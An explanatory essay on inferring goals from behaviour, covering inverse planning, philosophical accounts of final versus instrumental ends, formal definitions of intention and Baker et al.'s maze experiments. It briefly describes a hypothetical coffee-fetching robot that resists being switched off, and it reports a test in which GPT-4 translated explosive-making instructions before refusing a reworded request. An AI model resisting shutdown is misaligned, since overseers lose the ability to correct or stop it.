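# Telling Final Goals from Subgoals by Watching What People Do

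## How a goal is inferred from an action

Goal inference is working out what someone wants from what they do. Suppose a person crosses a kitchen, opens a cupboard and takes out a cup. An observer will assume, almost without noticing, that the person wanted the cup, but the same movements fit other goals. The person may have wanted tea and taken the cup as a step towards making it. Or they may have wanted to air a damp cupboard and taken out the cup only because it was within reach. Watching more closely may not help, since a person with any of these goals could make the same movements.

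A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental step is an action or state that the agent pursues only because it leads to something else. Psychologists have built mathematical models of how people infer goals from behaviour, and computer scientists want machines to do the same, because helping people requires knowing what they want. Before asking whether a goal is final or instrumental, we need to explain how an observer infers any goal from movements.

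Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare inferring goals from actions with vision. Many different scenes could produce the same flat image on the eye, but people see one scene because they make strong assumptions about how the world produces images. When they interpret actions, their main assumption is that people pursue their goals sensibly.

### Acting sensibly, with and without a mind

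The best-known statement of that assumption is in *True Believers*, by the philosopher Dennett (1981), which describes a strategy for predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional stance. The observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further those wants in light of those beliefs. To work out the wants, the observer starts with familiar basic ones (food, comfort, the absence of pain and so on) and adds desires for whatever the agent takes to be the best means to them. Anyone who attributes a bizarre desire needs a special explanation for it.

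Dennett's strategy predicts people's actions from their wants. Goal inference reverses this reasoning, working backwards from an action to the wants that would have made it sensible.

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra thought that infants might infer goals without attributing mental states. In their teleological stance, the observer relates an action, an end state, and the physical constraints on reaching it. The end state counts as the goal if the action is the most justifiable way of reaching it that the constraints allow. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, call this the principle of rational action. They illustrate the difference from Dennett's stance with the riddle about why the chicken crossed the road: "to get to the other side" refers to the chicken's future position, while "it wanted to be on the other side"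 refers to its mental state.

The two answers usually work equally well, but they differ when the agent is wrong about something. Suppose a flatmate moved the cups overnight, and in the morning the person opens the old cupboard. An observer who considers only the action and the actual kitchen can't explain this as an attempt to get a cup, because the cups aren't there, but an observer who also considers beliefs can, because the action is efficient in the kitchen as the person believes it to be. Csibra and Gergely describe the difference this way in *Teleological understanding of actions*, and they suspect that even adults don't consider mental states until they have some reason to think a belief is false. *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that simple goal attribution fails when an agent acts on a false belief.

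An observer who knows any two of the scheme's three parts can work out the third. The observer can predict the action from the goal and the constraints, or infer the goal from the action and the constraints, even if the agent never reaches it. The observer can also infer a hidden constraint from the action and the goal. For example, Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, points out that anyone who sees a person drilling a corkscrew into a bottle will assume that there is a cork in it.

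Csibra and Gergely argue that an observer who expects something to move by the shortest path is already assuming a goal. A path can only be the shortest one to a particular place, so the observer must have already picked where it ends.

### From the principle to a calculation

Two observers could disagree about what is "most justifiable." Baker and colleagues replaced this judgment with a calculation. Their method, inverse planning, infers goals by working out which ones would have made the observed actions a sensible plan. Like the teleological stance, the basic version assumes that the agent knows the layout of its surroundings, so the observer need not consider false beliefs.

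The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a series of choices. It consists of

- a set of states, such as the places where a person could be standing;
- the actions available in each state;
- the probability that an action in one state leads to another (the name "Markov" marks the assumption that only the present state and action matter, and not the history);
- a reward function, which is a rule giving each state or action a number that says how much the agent wants it.

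In the basic model of Baker and colleagues, every action carries a small penalty, or negative reward, until the agent reaches its goal state. The agent therefore does best by reaching the goal with the smallest total penalty.

Now take one candidate goal, $g$. For each state $s$, let $V_g(s)$ be the value of being there, which is minus the total cost the agent can still expect to pay before it reaches $g$. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is then the value of wherever the action leads, averaged over the possibilities, less the cost $C(a)$ of the action itself. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, write it as

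$$Q_g(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_g(s')-C(a).$$

A perfect agent would always take the action with the highest $Q$. Real people dither and take wrong turnings, and an observer who assumed perfection would have to throw out a goal at the first stray step. So the model has the agent choose by a softmax rule, under which better actions are more likely and worse ones remain possible:

$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}.$$

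The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks its best action. If one action is better than another by one unit of cost, the agent takes it $e^{\beta}$ times as often. At $\beta=0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of an error approaches zero. Dennett advised starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards as circumstances dictate, and $\beta$ is a crude measure of how far to revise.

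What remains is to turn the formula round. It gives the probability of an action if the goal is $g$, and the observer wants the probability of the goal given the actions. Bayes' rule supplies it:

$$P(g\mid a_1,\dots,a_T)\;\propto\;P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid s_t,g).$$

$P(g)$ is the prior, the probability the observer gave to the goal before seeing any actions. It plays the same role as Dennett's rules about which desires to expect. The observer multiplies the prior by the probability of each action given that goal, does the same for every other candidate goal, and rescales the results to sum to one. The candidates make up the hypothesis space, the set of goals the observer can consider. A goal outside this set gets no probability, however well it fits the actions.

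Researchers still build on these ideas. In an example from *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026), Ali chooses a bar with a probability proportional to the exponential of its quality minus its distance from his work. A woman who meets him there uses Bayes' rule to revise her guess about where he works. The model in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) computes a probability for each candidate goal at every time step, using a complete list of the possible combinations of goals and beliefs.

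### A kitchen with two goals

A small case shows the machinery at work. A person stands in the doorway of a kitchen. One step ahead is the middle of the floor, and one step further is the counter. The cupboard is one step to the left of the counter and the fridge one step to the right. Tables block the diagonals, so the only way to either is past the counter. Each step costs 1, and so does standing still. The observer considers two goals, reaching the cupboard and reaching the fridge, gives each a prior of 0.5, and sets $\beta=1$. To keep the sums short, the value of a place is minus the length of the shortest remaining route. (Baker and colleagues also allow for the agent's own later slips, which changes the figures and leaves the logic alone.)

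The person walks to the middle of the floor, then to the counter, then to the cupboard. If the goal is the cupboard, stepping left on the last move reaches it in one step, so that action has a value of −1. Standing still wastes a step, for −2. Going to the fridge or back towards the door uses one step and leaves two more, for −3. The exponentials of these values are about 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.05, and dividing each by their sum gives a probability of 0.61 for the step to the cupboard. If the goal is the fridge, the same step is one of the two worst choices and has a probability of 0.08.

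| Move | Probability if the goal is the cupboard | Probability if the goal is the fridge | Probability of the cupboard afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway to middle of floor | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Middle of floor to counter | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Counter to cupboard | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

The walk to the counter is purposeful, but it does not help an observer tell which of the two goals the person has. Only actions that make more sense for one goal than for the other provide evidence. Here a single such step moves the observer from even odds to about seven to one.

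How much the step changes the observer's belief depends on $\beta$. With $\beta=2$, the step to the cupboard raises the cupboard's probability to 0.98, since a careful agent would rarely take that step by mistake. With $\beta=0.5$, the probability rises only to 0.73. The result also depends on the prior. If the observer knows that this person goes to the fridge four times out of five, the cupboard starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.65 after the same step with $\beta=1$.

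The layout also matters. Without the table on the right, the fridge is one step from the middle of the floor, so a person who walks on to the counter has passed up a direct route to the fridge. By the time they reach the counter, the probability that the cupboard is their goal is already 0.73, although they have moved exactly as before. Baker and colleagues found that adults watching animated figures in mazes make the same kind of inference when a figure doesn't take a short cut.

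### Machines that learn what people want

Computer scientists study a version of the same problem called inverse reinforcement learning, which means recovering a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) posed it for optimal behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The definition in Arora and Doshi's *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) requires only the agent's observed behaviour or its policy, meaning its rule for choosing an action in each state. Several versions use the softmax rule from the kitchen example, and some add an explicit prior over rewards, which makes the mathematics hard to distinguish from that of inverse planning. Baker and colleagues use the two names side by side.

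A reward function can assign any number to any state, so the hypothesis space is huge and many reward functions will fit the same behaviour. But Baker and colleagues note that people usually attribute more structured goals, such as getting to an object or getting to it by a certain route.

The larger difference is in purpose. Psychologists use inverse planning as a theory of observers, so it succeeds if its probabilities match people's judgments, including their mistaken ones. Ng and Russell had in mind a scientific use, finding out what reward a natural system is optimising, and a practical one, letting a machine acquire a skill from someone who has it. For the practical use, the inferred reward has to be right, or nearly so, because the machine will act on it.

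*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee. The robot should try to get people what they want, while still learning what that is, rather than seek coffee for itself. The paper adds that efficient behaviour can be a poor way to teach a robot. Someone making coffee quickly never shows where the spare beans are, so a person who knows that a robot is learning might do better to slow down and explain.

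A value learner is a machine that infers what people want, from their behaviour or other evidence, in order to act on it. Inverse reinforcement learning is one technique for building such a machine. Mistaking a subgoal for a final goal has practical consequences for a value learner because it acts on what it infers. If a household robot sees someone open a cupboard to get a cup and wrongly concludes that the person likes open cupboards, it will go around opening cupboards.

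### One goal, and a price on every step

The basic model doesn't help with that mistake. It gives each agent one goal, a single state that the agent pursues until it gets there, and penalizes every step before that state. In a limited sense, then, every action in the model is instrumental and every goal is final, but this is the modeller's starting assumption rather than something the observer inferred from the agent's actions.

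If the candidate goals include "the cupboard is open" and "the cup is in hand", the observer has to treat them as rivals. Both fit while the person is crossing the floor. When the person reaches past the open door for the cup, the observer rules out the open cupboard, because an agent who wanted only that would have stopped. This is usually right. But the model can't represent what a human onlooker would think, which is that the person wanted the cupboard open in order to get the cup. Nor can it represent someone who wanted both to air the cupboard and to get a cup. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values bear rational relations to each other, and a model that allows only one goal can't represent such relations.

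A model with a single fixed goal also handles detours poorly, because it can explain a path that strays from the shortest route only as noise, meaning a low $\beta$. If a person goes to the sink to fill the kettle before fetching a cup from the cupboard, the model treats the trip to the sink as an error in walking to the cupboard.

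## What makes a goal final, instrumental or neither

A person making tea goes to the sink on purpose, to fill the kettle. She fills it for the sake of the tea, and she may want the tea for its own sake. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle used "for the sake of" to put occupations in order: people make bridles for the sake of riding, and cavalrymen ride for the sake of victory. He argued that such a series has to end, because if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on for ever and their desire would be "empty and vain".

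Aristotle holds that some ends are more final than others. People choose wealth and flutes for the sake of something else, and happiness only for itself. Honour and pleasure fall in between, because people choose them both for themselves and as a means to happiness. His reason for saying that people choose honour and pleasure for themselves is that "if nothing resulted from them we should still choose each of them". This is a counterfactual test, since it depends on what people would choose if honour and pleasure led to nothing else.

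### Asking why

Anscombe's *Intention* (1963) approached the same order by asking why someone is acting. A man is moving his arm up and down. If we ask why, the answer is that he is pumping water. He is pumping it to fill a house's water supply, and he is filling the supply to poison the people who live there, because the water contains poison. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each answer is often a further description of the same action. Here the action is a single arm movement, and each answer places it in a wider setting. On Anscombe's account, each description gives an intention in the action as previously described.

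The questions can go further. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, in *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, the man wants the occupants dead in order to bring down a regime. Anscombe thought that an action as a whole needs a point that makes it intelligible, such as pleasure, health or a better future. She also allowed for idle actions. Someone asked why she is drumming her fingers on a table may answer "no particular reason", which leaves no further "why?" to ask.

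The same entry describes how the philosopher Candace Vogler adapted Anscombe's questions to actions with several steps. A cook chops nuts, slices persimmons, adds watercress and tosses the salad with dressing. Each step makes sense because it leads towards the point where the action stops, and it would be irrational to go on chopping nuts after finishing the salad. Vogler calls this stopping point an "end", but it may not be an end in Aristotle's sense, which is something people want for itself. For example, the cook stops once the salad is dressed, but few people make a salad for its own sake.

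Aristotle's sense of "final" is the relevant one for an observer who wants to know what someone values. A final goal is something an agent pursues at least partly for its own sake, so the agent would still have some reason to want it if it led to nothing else. An instrumental step is something the agent pursues only because of what it leads to. Honour and pleasure count as final goals because people pursue them partly for their own sake, although they also serve as means. Anything an agent brings about without pursuing it is neither final nor instrumental.

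### Five stops on the way

To an onlooker, the following cases look much alike. The agent reaches something and then carries on.

- The environment forces the agent through a place. In the kitchen with tables across the diagonals, nobody gets to the cupboard without passing the counter.
- The agent adopts a milestone to make planning easier. A visitor crossing an unfamiliar city heads for the cathedral, which she can see from everywhere, and means to work out the rest from there.
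- The goal has more than one required part. A man wants to go home and post a letter, and he passes a postbox on the way.
- The end has constituents. A pianist plays the slow movement as part of playing a sonata.
- The action has a side effect that the agent foresees. A dentist who pulls a tooth knows that it will hurt.

Philosophers often use "means" broadly enough to cover several of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts as a means anything that may help bring about an end, whether by causing it, partly constituting it (as playing one measure partly constitutes playing a sonata), meeting a precondition or preventing an obstacle. This broad sense suits the question of what someone has reason to do, but an observer needs finer distinctions, because a pianist may love the sonata's slow movement, while no one has to care about the counter.

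Three counterfactual tests help. Each takes a candidate step and a suspected end.

- The skip test: if the end were available without the step, would the agent leave the step out?
- The swap test: if a cheaper way to the end turned up, would the agent take it?
- The stop test: once the agent had reached the step, would the agent stop there?

The answers are yes, yes and no for a pure means, and no, no and yes for something the agent wants only for itself.

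| Candidate step | Suspected end | Skip it? | Swap it? | Stop there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the counter | Reaching the cupboard | Yes | Yes, if someone moves a table | No |
| Reaching the cathedral | Crossing the city | Yes | Only for a large enough saving | Perhaps briefly, to plan the next leg |
| Posting the letter | Being at home | No | No, though a nearer postbox will do | No |
| Playing the slow movement | Playing the sonata | The question makes no sense | No | No |
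| Causing the patient pain | Removing the tooth | Yes | Yes | No |

The counter gets the answers of a pure means, and in the strict sense passing it is an instrumental step. But the person did not choose it over anything else and may never have given it a thought. (Whether onlookers treat such a place as a subgoal is a matter for experiments with mazes.)

The cathedral is harder, because the visitor may walk straight past a side street that would save her two minutes. The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of plans explains why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) summarizes his view that plans are typically partial, and that people fill them in as they go and tend not to reconsider them. Once the visitor has settled on the cathedral, she stops thinking about whether to go and thinks about how to get there, so the cathedral is an end for the purposes of that thinking.

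Bratman defends this stubbornness as useful in the long run, since people cannot always deliberate on the spot and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Critics answer that a useful pattern of reasoning could still be irrational in a particular case. Whoever is right, the visitor's refusal to take the side street is poor evidence that she wants to see the cathedral, unless the side street would save her enough to justify the trouble of planning again.

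That trouble is easy to overlook because it involves thinking rather than taking steps. *Problem Solving as Probabilistic Inference with Subgoaling* models people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Its planner looks for a chain of subgoals joined by simpler sub-plans, whereas a standard planner looks for one route from start to finish. An observer who counts only the agent's steps as effort, as in the kitchen example, will see no benefit in a milestone and may look for another goal to explain it.

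With the letter, the answers depend on which end the observer has in mind. If someone offers the man a lift home, he will still want to stop at the postbox, so posting the letter is not a means to being at home. But it may well be a means to something else, such as his sister reading the letter. If he could speak to her that evening, he might not post it. The stop test doesn't help here, because he has something else to do after posting the letter and would walk on however much he cared about posting it.

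The skip test fails for the sonata for a different reason: it can't be applied, because nobody can play the whole sonata without playing the slow movement. Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, uses this relation between part and whole to explain how happiness can be the most final end while people also want other things for their own sake. He argues that the ingredients of a happy life are for the sake of that life but can still be ends in themselves, because such a life consists of activities that are ends in themselves. To find out whether the pianist values the movement for itself, an observer would have to see whether she plays it alone. An observer who assumes that every part of a larger goal is only a means to it, an assumption that *Rationality Criteria for Complex Goal Systems* describes as common, won't think to check this.

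### Wanting something for itself and for its results

The tests conflict most over things people want both for their own sake and as a means to something else. Suppose a woman walks to her office. The walk takes 3 units of time and effort, but her enjoyment of it makes up for 2 of them, leaving a net loss of 1. The bus would take 2 units, so she walks.

One morning the office is closed and she can work from home. Walking anyway would cost her 3 and give her 2, so she stays in. By the skip test, the walk is purely a means. On another morning a neighbour offers her a lift that would cost her 1.5. She turns it down because the walk's net cost is only 1, so by the swap test the walk is more than a means. When she gets to the office she goes in and starts work, so by the stop test the walk is not her end.

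The swap test comes closest to the truth here, because her enjoyment is part of the reason she walks. The skip test misses the enjoyment because it detects only reasons that would be enough on their own to make her walk. If the enjoyment were worth 4, she would go for a walk on the day the office was closed, and the two tests would agree. The swap test can also measure the enjoyment. She accepts a lift once its cost falls below 1, which is 2 less than the walk's bare cost of 3, so her enjoyment of walking is worth 2.

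Or rather, it is whatever she gets from walking besides getting to work. Perhaps she hates walking and does it for her heart. The swap test can't show whether she walks for exercise or pleasure until the observer thinks of exercise as a possible end and offers her another way to get it. Refusing a substitute shows only that the agent wants something the substitute doesn't provide.

Sometimes there may be no settled answer to whether a goal is final or instrumental. *Rationality Criteria for Complex Goal Systems* notes that people often pursue a goal without having decided whether they want it ultimately or as a means. Environmental officials typically treat preserving biodiversity as an end in itself, but a philosopher may ask what further goal it serves. Answers also change over time. A woman who starts walking to save the fare may come to enjoy it and walk for its own sake.

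### Telling a means from a side effect

Worse, the patient's pain gets the same three answers in the table as the counter, although the dentist does not pursue the pain at all. She would happily remove the tooth without causing pain. She would also happily remove it without her instruments, but she does intend to use them.

Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), sharpens the contrast with two bombers. One bombs a school to terrorise the enemy population by killing the children. The other bombs a munitions plant next to a school, knowing that the children will die. Both contribute equally to the war effort, but only the first intends the deaths. The test is whether each attack would still achieve its purpose if no children died and everything else stayed the same. If someone had secretly evacuated the school, the attack on the plant would still have succeeded, but the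 attack on the school would have failed. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* similarly argues that an agent does not intend a death if her action "will not have failed if no one dies".

Two research groups have turned this idea into mathematics. Both use an influence diagram, which is a drawing of a decision with a node for each choice, each state of the world and each source of utility, and with arrows for cause and effect. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, begin with the agent's best policy, $\sigma^*$, and the best outcome that the agent can foresee from it. They then delete a set of nodes $I$ from the diagram and work out the best policy again. The agent intends the contents of $I$ if

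$$\sigma^*_{\setminus I}\neq\sigma^*,$$

and if no smaller set would have changed the policy.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the agent the outcome for nothing where Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues take it away. An agent intends an outcome if, with that outcome guaranteed anyway, some other course of action would be just as good. Let $\pi$ be what the agent does, $\hat\pi$ an alternative, and $Y$ a set of variables that includes the outcome. The main condition is

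$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big].$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from acting as it does. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if, in the circumstances listed in $W$, $Y$ still took the values $\pi$ would have given it. Here too, no smaller set of variables or circumstances may satisfy the condition.

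We can compare the definitions using Anscombe's example of the man at the pump. In one version, he says he doesn't care about the poison and is only doing his job. Suppose he gets a wage worth 5 to him once the cistern is full, the effort of pumping is worth -1 to him, and he is indifferent to the deaths. Pumping is then worth 4 to him and staying at home is worth 0.

| Result | If someone deletes it | If someone guarantees it | Status |
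|---|---|---|---|
| Full cistern | No wage, so he stays at home | He gets 5 for doing nothing, so he stays at home | Intended |
| Wage | He stays at home | He stays at home | Intended |
| Deaths | He pumps | He pumps | Side effect |

An assassin at the same pump gets no wage and values the deaths at 10. If the deaths would not happen whatever he did, he has no reason to pump. If they would happen anyway, staying at home is worth 10 and pumping only 9. By either definition, the assassin intends the deaths and the paid man does not, although an onlooker would see both men make the same movements.

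If an agent can only act or refrain, and the benefits of acting simply add up, the definitions can disagree only when the two options tie. Suppose the benefits total $B$, of which the results under test contribute $S$, and the drawbacks of acting total $c$. If those results are deleted, acting is worth $B-S-c$, and the agent refrains if $B-S<c$. If they are guaranteed instead, refraining is worth $S$ and acting is worth $B-c$, so refraining is at least as good if $B-S\le c$.

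The two definitions give different answers about circumstances that the agent didn't create. Suppose someone else put the poison in the well before the assassin arrived. If the diagram has a node for the poisoned well, deleting it removes the assassin's reason to pump. Read literally, the 2015 definition then implies that the assassin intends the well to contain poison, which is odd because the well would have contained poison whatever the assassin did. Ward and colleagues' definition avoids this result because guaranteeing the poison changes nothing. They prove that under their definition an agent never intends an outcome it believes it cannot influence. They criticise Joseph Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which also came after the 2015 one, for lacking this property.

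Ward and colleagues are also more careful about luck. In one of their examples, a spy sends signals to steer enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal gets lost and a submarine chooses the minefield at random, the spy did not intentionally cause it to go there, even though the spy wanted it to.

### Do people draw the line in the same place?

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues meant their definition to describe human judgment. They combined it with Bayesian inverse planning so that an observer can infer an agent's intentions from an action even when unsure what the agent values. They asked 100 people about a man, Hank, who diverts a runaway trolley from the main track to a side track, killing whoever is there. Across eleven versions, the number of people on the tracks varied, and Hank's brother was sometimes among them. In every version, participants were more likely to think that Hank acted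 to save the people on the main track than to kill those on the side track. The model's predictions correlated with the participants' answers at 0.97.

The fit is impressive, but all eleven versions used the same layout, in which nobody's death helps to stop the trolley. The experiment therefore tested whether people can infer a wish to kill, not whether they can tell a means from a side effect. On the second question, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues rely on published findings about a track that loops back, where the trolley will hit five people unless it first hits one man and stops. In their model, an agent who diverts the trolley onto the loop intends it to hit the man but doesn't intend his death. People judge this less permissible than diverting the trolley onto an ordinary side track, but those are judgments about what Hank may do, so they support a claim about inferred intentions only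 indirectly.

An observer of a real agent has no diagram of its beliefs and values, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version of their definition, in which the observer fixes an outcome in the world and watches whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always maximises expected utility, however the observer intervenes, and switches from its original behaviour whenever the alternative is at least as good.

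Ward and colleagues' own trial with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, shows how the behavioural test can go wrong. The model translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have alerted the model to what the text was, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. The test could also misjudge a man who is paid to work the pump and knows nothing of the poison. If he is told that the water has already killed the people in the house, he may stop pumping in horror, and the test would then imply that he had intended to kill them.

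Neither definition separates final goals from instrumental steps, and neither group set out to do that. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee. It acquires beans, works the espresso machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off, and it intends all of these as well as the coffee. The diagram does show the difference, because the coffee has an arrow directly into the robot's utility, while the beans affect utility only through the coffee. Something the robot wanted both for its own sake and for its results would have both kinds of connection. But the person drawing the diagram must already know which arrows to include.

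An observer without the diagram can recover part of the order by guaranteeing one outcome at a time and watching what the robot does. The robot stops looking for beans if someone guarantees the coffee, but it still goes to the espresso machine if someone guarantees the beans.

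## How adults infer a stop on the way to a goal

Someone watching a stranger in the street usually has only the stranger's route to go on. They can't guarantee that the stranger will get coffee and then see which errands become unnecessary. The route gives some evidence about the places along it, because people go out of their way for things they want.

Baker and colleagues open their 2009 paper with a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and starts running the other way. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind about where she was going, or she may have just posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. The researchers turned each explanation into a version of inverse planning and tested which version best predicted what adults think when they watch animated figures move through mazes.

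### Four ways to explain a turn

The first version, M1, is the basic model from the kitchen example. It assumes one goal for the whole path, so it can explain the woman's turn only as an error.

M2 allows the goal to change. After each step, the agent draws a new goal with probability $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0, M2 is the same as M1. The higher $\gamma$ is, the less an agent's earlier steps count as evidence about what it wants now.

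M3 allows a stop on the way. Before setting out, the agent adopts a subgoal with probability $\kappa$, and any open square of the maze is equally likely to be that subgoal. In the fuller version that Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, sets out, the agent can go on adding subgoals, each with probability $\kappa$, but the experiments allowed at most one. To find the probability of a path with a stop at $m$ and a destination $g$, the observer cuts the path at the time $k$ when the agent first reaches $m$:

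$$P(\text{path}\mid m,g)=\prod_{t=1}^{k-1}P(a_t\mid s_t,m)\;\prod_{t=k}^{T-1}P(a_t\mid s_t,g).$$

The agent walks to $m$ as if $m$ were its only goal, then walks to $g$ in the same way. Baker and colleagues call $g$ the "final goal", but they mean only that it comes last, so "destination" is a safer word.

The last candidate, H, is a rule of thumb that the agent's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards. H uses only the latest step, which makes it equivalent to M2 with $\gamma$ set to 1. Other researchers had proposed similar rules to explain how people recognise purposeful movement. If H had predicted people's judgments as well as the other three, there would have been little reason to think observers track an agent's whole path.

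### Guessing where a figure is going

In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's volunteer pool watched films of a small circle moving across a 17-by-9 grid, and were asked to imagine that the circle was an intelligent alien. The grid had three possible goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall rising from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap in it. Each film paused partway, and the participants picked the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it. The experiment used 99 films.

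The second experiment used 16 other people and 95 films adapted from the first set. The participants saw a longer path and then judged which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point on it. In a third experiment, 23 people predicted an alien's next trip. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average ratings.

| Model | Experiment 1: current goal | Experiment 2: earlier goal | Experiment 3: next trip |
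|---|---|---|---|
| M1, one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2, changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3, a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H, latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Baker and colleagues got these figures by fitting each model to a random sample of the ratings and testing it on the rest, 10,000 times for each experiment. This guards against a model scoring best only because it has more parameters to adjust.

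In the first experiment, H came very close to M2. On most paths, the latest step points towards the same goal as the whole path, so remembering earlier steps adds nothing. The two models differ when an alien has walked around a wall with a gap in it and its latest step fits A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. H does not account for the gap, so it rates A and B about equally.

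If the alien then stepped clearly towards B, people immediately switched to B. M2 did the same, by inferring a change of goal. M3 shifted only weakly towards B, and A was still more probable under M1.

M1 fitted people's ratings best with $\beta$ at 0.5. At that value, an agent choosing between two actions one unit of cost apart takes the better one only about 1.6 times as often as the worse. M1 needed a value this low to account for the few aliens that took odd routes, but the same value applied to every alien, so the model treated them all as poor at choosing routes. M2 had another way to explain odd routes, so it could use a $\beta$ of 2, at which the agent takes the better action about 7.4 times as often.

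But M2's explanation also has a weakness. The model fit best when $\gamma$ was 0.25. A newly drawn goal can be the same as the old one, so with three goals, the goal actually changes about once every six steps. Baker and colleagues consider this value low and take it as a sign that people expect goals to persist, but it still implies about two changes of goal on a path of a dozen or so steps.

M3, the subgoal model, scored poorly in the second experiment, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Baker and colleagues compared people's answers with M3's inference about the alien's final destination, which stays the same throughout a path. A participant who thought the alien had planned all along to visit A and then B might reasonably answer A when asked about its goal early on. M3 can represent that plan, but its output would still be B. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum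 and Saxe, 2007) had reported a correlation of about 0.78 for an earlier subgoal model on this kind of task, so M3's low score may be partly due to the details of the modelling. The changing-goals model did better in that study too, with a correlation of up to 0.95.

### Why an observer shouldn't see a stop at every bend

Unlike M1, M3 lets an observer place a subgoal anywhere, so there is a danger of explaining any wobble in a path as a place the agent wanted to visit. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who usually walks home from work fairly directly, with small deviations. She may have gone to the market one day and the post office another, or she may just not walk in straight lines.

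Bayes' rule limits explanations that add a stop, without any extra rule against them. A person could stop in many places, and the prior probability that she stops at all is divided among them. Each particular stop therefore has a low prior probability, so the observer should prefer it to "she is going home" only if it explains the path much better. Statisticians call this effect the Bayesian Occam's razor.

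The third experiment used a grid of 17 by 8, or 136 squares, and M3 matched people's predictions best with $\kappa=0.6$ and $\beta=5$. Suppose an alien takes a slightly indirect route through one particular square, stepping diagonally out and back where two straight steps would have done. That adds about 0.8 to the cost of the trip. If the alien wants only to reach its destination, the detour is about $e^{-5\times 0.8}\approx 0.018$ times as likely as it would be if the alien meant to stop at that square. After one trip the two explanations compare like this:

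$$\text{stop at that square: } \frac{0.6}{136}\approx 0.0044 \qquad\quad \text{no stop: } 0.4\times 0.018\approx 0.0073$$

The odds are about 5 to 3 against a stop, even though the observer initially thought a stop somewhere was more likely than not. Now suppose the alien starts from a different place and makes a similar detour through the same square. The stop explains both trips, so its weight stays at 0.0044. Without a stop, the observer has to accept two unlikely detours, and the weight falls to $0.4\times 0.018^2$, or about 0.00013. The odds are now about 33 to 1 in favour of the stop, and a third such trip would raise them to about 1,800 to 1.

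Dividing by 136 applies the razor. An observer who noticed the bend first, and then gave that one square the whole 0.6, would favour a stop by about 82 to 1 after a single trip. If the detour added 2 to the cost instead of 0.8, one trip would be enough even with the division, with odds of about 240 to 1.

This arithmetic simplifies the model. M3 compares every square, though several neighbouring squares may explain the same bend almost equally well, and it allows for the alien's mistakes on the way to the stop. But the simplified version shows why the exact value of $\kappa$ hardly matters. Even with $\kappa$ at 0.05, the odds would be roughly even after two trips and about 63 to 1 in favour of a stop after three. Baker found that M3 matched people's judgments well with $\kappa$ anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95, so the best-fitting value of 0.6 doesn't measure how often people expect others to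 stop on the way to a goal.

### Predicting the next trip

Baker and colleagues had tried the idea on a smaller scale in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. Sixteen people were told that a mouse had learned a more or less direct path to a piece of cheese, and then watched it run there. In one condition, the mouse made four direct trips from different starting points. In the other, the first trip was the same, but on later trips the mouse ran to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box before turning towards the cheese. After each trip, participants judged whether the mouse would run straight to the cheese or go by way of the spot if it started somewhere new.

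People who saw only direct trips always expected another direct trip. People who saw the indirect trips also expected a direct one at first, but with every trip they became more confident that the mouse would visit the spot. All eight trips passed through the spot in both conditions, so visiting it could have been part of the mouse's goal in either, but people inferred this only when the spot was out of the way.

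In their third experiment of 2009, Baker and colleagues separated the possible reasons for inferring a stop. An alien made four trips to one marked destination, and after each trip the participants rated two possible routes from a new starting point, one direct and one through a particular square. The researchers varied whether there was a wall, whether the trips were direct, and whether the square was near or far from the destination.

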